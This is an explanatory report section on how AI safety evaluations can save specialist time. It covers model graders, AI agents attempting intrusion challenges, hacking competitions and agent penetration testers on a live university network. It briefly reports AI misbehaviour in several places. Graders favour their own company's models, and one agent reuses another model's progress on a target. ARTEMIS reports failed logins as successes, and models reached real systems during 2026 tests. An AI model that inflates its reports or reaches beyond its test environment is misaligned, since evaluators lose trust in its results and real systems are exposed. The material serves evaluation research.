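Developers already use software for parts of the specialist's job. A language model can mark answers using a guide that a specialist wrote. An AI agent, a model that plans and takes actions on its own, can attempt a task in place of a human subject or do some of a penetration tester's work. Public hacking competitions can also supply human scores that a developer would otherwise pay for. These methods all save specialist hours, but someone still has to check the results, and checking gets harder as models improve.

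### Model graders

Grading by hand takes a lot of time. In Amazon's trial, two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or organised crime scored every plan. If their scores were far apart, for example by three or more points on an 11-point scale, another expert scored the plan too. The group sizes that Gupta and colleagues report imply about 709 plans, so the trial needed at least:

709 × 4 = 2,836 reviews

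At an hour each and $70 an hour, that would cost about $199,000. Gupta and colleagues say this reliance on experts limits how large such trials can be. They suggest that AI systems could score each plan first, with experts checking the scores.

OpenAI has used a model to grade long answers about biological threats. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wrote the questions and detailed grading guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous biological agents in national security settings. The grader was a version of o1-preview without the usual safeguards, presumably because a safeguarded model might have refused to read the answers. OpenAI compared the model's grades with those of one trusted biosecurity expert, then used the expert's comments to revise the guide and the grader.

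An automated grader saves money because it can be reused. Suppose three specialists each mark the same sample of 50 answers to check the grader, at 15 minutes an answer. That takes 37.5 hours and costs $2,625 at $70 an hour. In the earlier example, having four specialists each mark all 200 answers cost $14,000, or $70,000 for five AI models. If the sample shows that the grader is reliable, the grader can mark all five sets for little more than the cost of computing. But a new model may write different kinds of answers, so the developer should have specialists mark a fresh sample from time to time.

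The evidence on reliability is mixed. Jin and colleagues compared grades from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with those from their three experts in chemical and biological safety. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.78 for how well models resisted harmful requests and 0.63 for how usable any harmful content was. With only 50 answers of each type, the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.38 to 0.79).

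The grader also scored the models' defences 23.8 points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale, and the harmful content 18.4 points higher. This made the defences look stronger, and the harmful content more usable, than the experts thought they were. Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't correct this, because the gap on defences averaged 17 points for conversations the grader labelled safe and 40 for those it labelled unsafe.

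Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. But a developer's safety threshold is usually absolute. The experts gave the defences an average of about 59 points and the grader gave them 82.5, so with a pass mark of 70, the same conversations would fail if the experts scored them and pass if the grader did.

AI graders can also favour particular companies' models. GPT-4o mini scored harmful content from OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five graders from other model families. For other companies' models, the gap was 1.4 to 2.6 points. *ProfBench* (2025), whose marking guides come from professionals including chemists with doctorates, also found that graders favoured certain providers, and it proposes ways to reduce the bias. A developer that grades its own model with another of its models should at least compare the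 marks with those from a competitor's model.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety test with versions adapted for South Korea, breaks the grader's task into yes-or-no questions. Two people labelled 1,489 items and agreed on 94% of them. The paper compares 24 grader set-ups by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a grader catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The graders did worst on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, where the best F1 was 0.807, compared with 0.891 for political violence. If misses and false alarms are equally common, a grader with an F1 of 0.807 misses about 19% of harmful items. The true miss rate is probably a little higher, because 0.807 was the best of 24 results on the same labels.

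Model graders may do better in other subjects. *PRBench* (2025) tests professional reasoning outside biology, chemistry and cyber. Two of its three model graders agreed with experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.60, compared with 0.59).

Specialists still have to write the guide and deal with answers it doesn't cover. If an answer uses the faster enzyme from the earlier PCR example, a model grader might accept it, or might follow the guide and reject it. The developer won't know which unless a specialist checks such cases. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose which model did the grading, how they modified it, how the grading worked, and whether they compared it with human graders or other automated ones.

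### Can an AI agent replace human subjects?

RAND later gave AI agents the same computer intrusion challenges that Aguirre and colleagues had set for people. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a program got stuck.

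Participants in the human trial had eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. If RAND had paid all 157 of them $40 an hour for the full eight hours, wages alone would have cost about $50,000. Running an agent is a cheaper way to find out whether AI can complete a challenge, and a developer can do it within days of finishing a new model.

RAND's agent test was cheap, but it had no control arm, so it doesn't show how much better people do with AI than without it. The RAND staff who ran the agent also knew that every challenge had a solution. A novice might choose the wrong tool, fail to notice that a program has stalled, or give up. Researchers can record these mistakes in human trials, and they matter because models working alone often beat the novices they are supposed to help.

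However, these differences matter less when an agent can complete an attack from a simple request, because the user's skill then has little effect on the result. The main obstacles left for a novice are installing the agent and getting it to cooperate. Sperisen and colleagues say that some people may still find installation daunting, but that chatbots can help with it. In laboratory biology, by contrast, a person still has to handle the cells and liquids, so an agent's success on a computer is weaker evidence of what a novice could achieve.

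Agent tests also need careful supervision. In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. This saved time and money, but a tester who hadn't noticed would have overestimated what the model could do from a fresh start. Testers need to reset the target between runs and read enough of the record to see how the agent succeeded.

Sperisen and colleagues think that challenges of this type may soon be too easy to be informative. They want tests with defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, because AI may be strengthening defence as well. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build and depend on the defenders' skill. For example, if two defenders each earned $90 an hour for 20 eight-hour test runs, their wages would total $28,800, over a thousand times the model fees for the original challenges.

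AI agents could do some of the defending in cyber tests, which would save wages. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of a competition in which teams attack each other's systems while keeping their own running, and noted that tests against a live opponent were still scarce. A weak defending agent would make the attacker look more dangerous than it is, so someone with experience of real networks would still need to judge whether the defence was realistic.

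### Open competitions as human comparison groups

Hacking competitions attract far more people than a developer could easily hire. In November 2025, Hack The Box, the training company whose practice machines Meta used, ran a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid with 36 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 1,078 teams attempted at least one challenge, of which 958 were human-only and 120 used AI agents under human supervision. Of the teams using AI, 87 (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

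The teams chose their own group, so comparing the groups is not equivalent to running a very large uplift trial. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an entrant's account of the AI competition, reports that $50,000 in AI credits was on offer to the top three teams. 0ca's agent, BoxPwnr, solved 38 of 45 flags (the hidden pieces of text that prove success) and finished fifth. 0ca started the agent, watched it and encouraged it to try something new when it gave up. A person who can do this is probably already more skilled than the average entrant in the human-only group.

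A difference in skill could produce the whole gap. Suppose skilled teams have a 90% chance of solving at least one challenge and casual teams have a 30% chance, and AI makes no difference to either. If 70% of the AI teams are skilled but only 27% of the human-only teams are, the success rates will be:

AI teams: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 72%

Human-only teams: 0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.30 ≈ 46%

These are almost exactly the observed rates. The shares are invented, and AI probably did help many teams, but the competition can't show how much.

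A later event suggests that strong teams are especially likely to use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, though they made up only 2.7% of registered accounts. According to the article, Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the high rankings.

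Some people in a human-only group may also be using AI. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes competitors adopting AI systems quickly and sometimes misusing them. AI use in the human-only group would make AI look less helpful than it is, while the difference in skill would make it look more helpful. A paid trial can reduce both problems by assigning people to groups at random and monitoring their computers.

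Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. This is an average of the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved can raise it. Suppose AI teams solve an easy challenge 80% of the time and human-only teams 40%, while on a hard one the rates are 5% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. But the average solve rates are 42.5% and 20.5%, a ratio of only about 2.1.

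The advantage was much smaller among the best teams, falling to 1.69 in the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Accounts differ on speed. Hack The Box's report says that among all teams that solved challenges, AI teams were 43% faster, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only ones.

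Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, and its report recommends that employers invest in training. The results may still be right, but the report's advice on hiring and training deserves more caution than its count of solved challenges.

A developer can still use a competition to find out what very good human teams can do. The perfect score at NeuroGrid shows that all 36 challenges were solvable, and the fastest human times roughly indicate how hard they were. Comparisons between years are less reliable. Two teams completed every challenge in Hack The Box's 2024 benchmark event and 15 did in 2026, but the challenges had also changed. Biology has no obvious equivalent, for the same reason that the builders of a weapons test can't let just anyone submit questions.

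### Agents that do specialist work

Agents may also be able to replace some specialists. Writing about Claude's results in hacking competitions, Anthropic argues that running more agents is easier than finding more human security experts. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested this substitution on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for security flaws, and the university fixed what they found. The team built its own agent system, ARTEMIS, and ran it in two versions that used different models.

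| Tester | Cost per hour | Reports | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, cheaper version | $18 | 11 | 55% |
| ARTEMIS, more expensive version | $59 | 11 | 82% |
| Ten professionals | $60 (average US salary) | 7.1 each | 97% |

Comparing $18 with $60 an hour can mislead, because the $18 version beat only half of the professionals. The more expensive version placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but it cost almost as much per hour as a salaried tester. However, $60 understates what it costs to hire a professional for a study. Lin and colleagues calculated that figure from an average salary of about $125,000, without benefits. They paid their own participants a flat $2,000 for a requested ten hours or more, or up to $200 an hour.

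False reports take up some of the saving, because somebody has to check them. Over the ten hours that counted, the cheaper version cost about $182 and the other about $590. If a $60-an-hour professional spent an hour checking each of their 11 reports, checking would add $660 to either bill. The cheaper version produced six valid reports and the other nine, so:

($182 + $660) / 6 ≈ $140 per valid report

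($590 + $660) / 9 ≈ $139 per valid report

The cheaper version saves no money if each report takes an hour to check. It would still be cheaper if checking took only a few minutes, as it may for simple flaws.

A member of the research team also watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. The researchers who watched the agents were computer science students with some security experience, so this job didn't require senior specialists. Even so, one student at an assumed $25 an hour would raise the cheaper version's cost from $18 to $43 an hour. After the 2026 incidents in which models reached real systems during tests, a developer could hardly leave out this supervision.

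ARTEMIS could investigate several leads at once, which the professionals could not. But it struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces, and it sometimes reported that a login had succeeded when it had failed. It also tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals looked for what else the flaw made possible. SC Media describes a similar weakness in another comparison. An agent worked for an hour without finding the cause of a security problem, which a human analyst found in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents work well when they have enough direction and a clear target. A specialist may have to provide both.

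The ARTEMIS study is too small for significance tests. The professionals had ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and the IT staff approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. For now, a sensible way to save specialist time might be to let agents search widely and pay professionals to check the findings and pursue the difficult ones.

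### Who checks the grader?

All these savings depend on someone being able to recognise a good result, which is a problem once models outscore the specialists. Zhang and colleagues warn that the field is nearing the point where even experts can't reliably evaluate what models produce. Models already outscore experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but developers can still mark it because the question writers supplied an answer key. There may be no key for a new plan or an unusual experimental design.

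Checking a model grader against an expert assumes that the expert is right. Suppose an expert gives the correct yes-or-no verdict 70% of the time, a model grader does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

A grader only as accurate as the expert would agree with the expert 58% of the time, and a perfect grader would agree only 70% of the time, so the agreement score does little to distinguish a mediocre grader from an excellent one. A developer who adjusted the grader until it agreed with the expert 95% of the time would mostly be training it to repeat the expert's mistakes.

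Asking a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. When Jin and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's grades of harmful content with those of five other models, the rank correlations were only 0.42 to 0.58. Disagreement of this size shows that some of the graders are unreliable, but not which ones. High agreement wouldn't show that the grades are correct, because models, like experts, can share mistakes.

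Physical trials avoid part of this problem because instruments can measure most of the results, as they did in Active Site's laboratory. If a specialist could no longer tell which of two protocols was better, people could try both. Computer intrusion tests scored by a program have the same advantage. Laboratory results could also show whether a model grader's scores predict success in practice.

Gupta and colleagues accept that their experts' estimates of whether a plan would work are forecasts that no one can ethically test. Specialists must therefore judge whether success in a trial with a harmless substitute would carry over to a dangerous organism, and which obstacles the trial left out. A model may answer virology questions better than they can, but if they relied on it for these judgements, they would have no independent way to check them.
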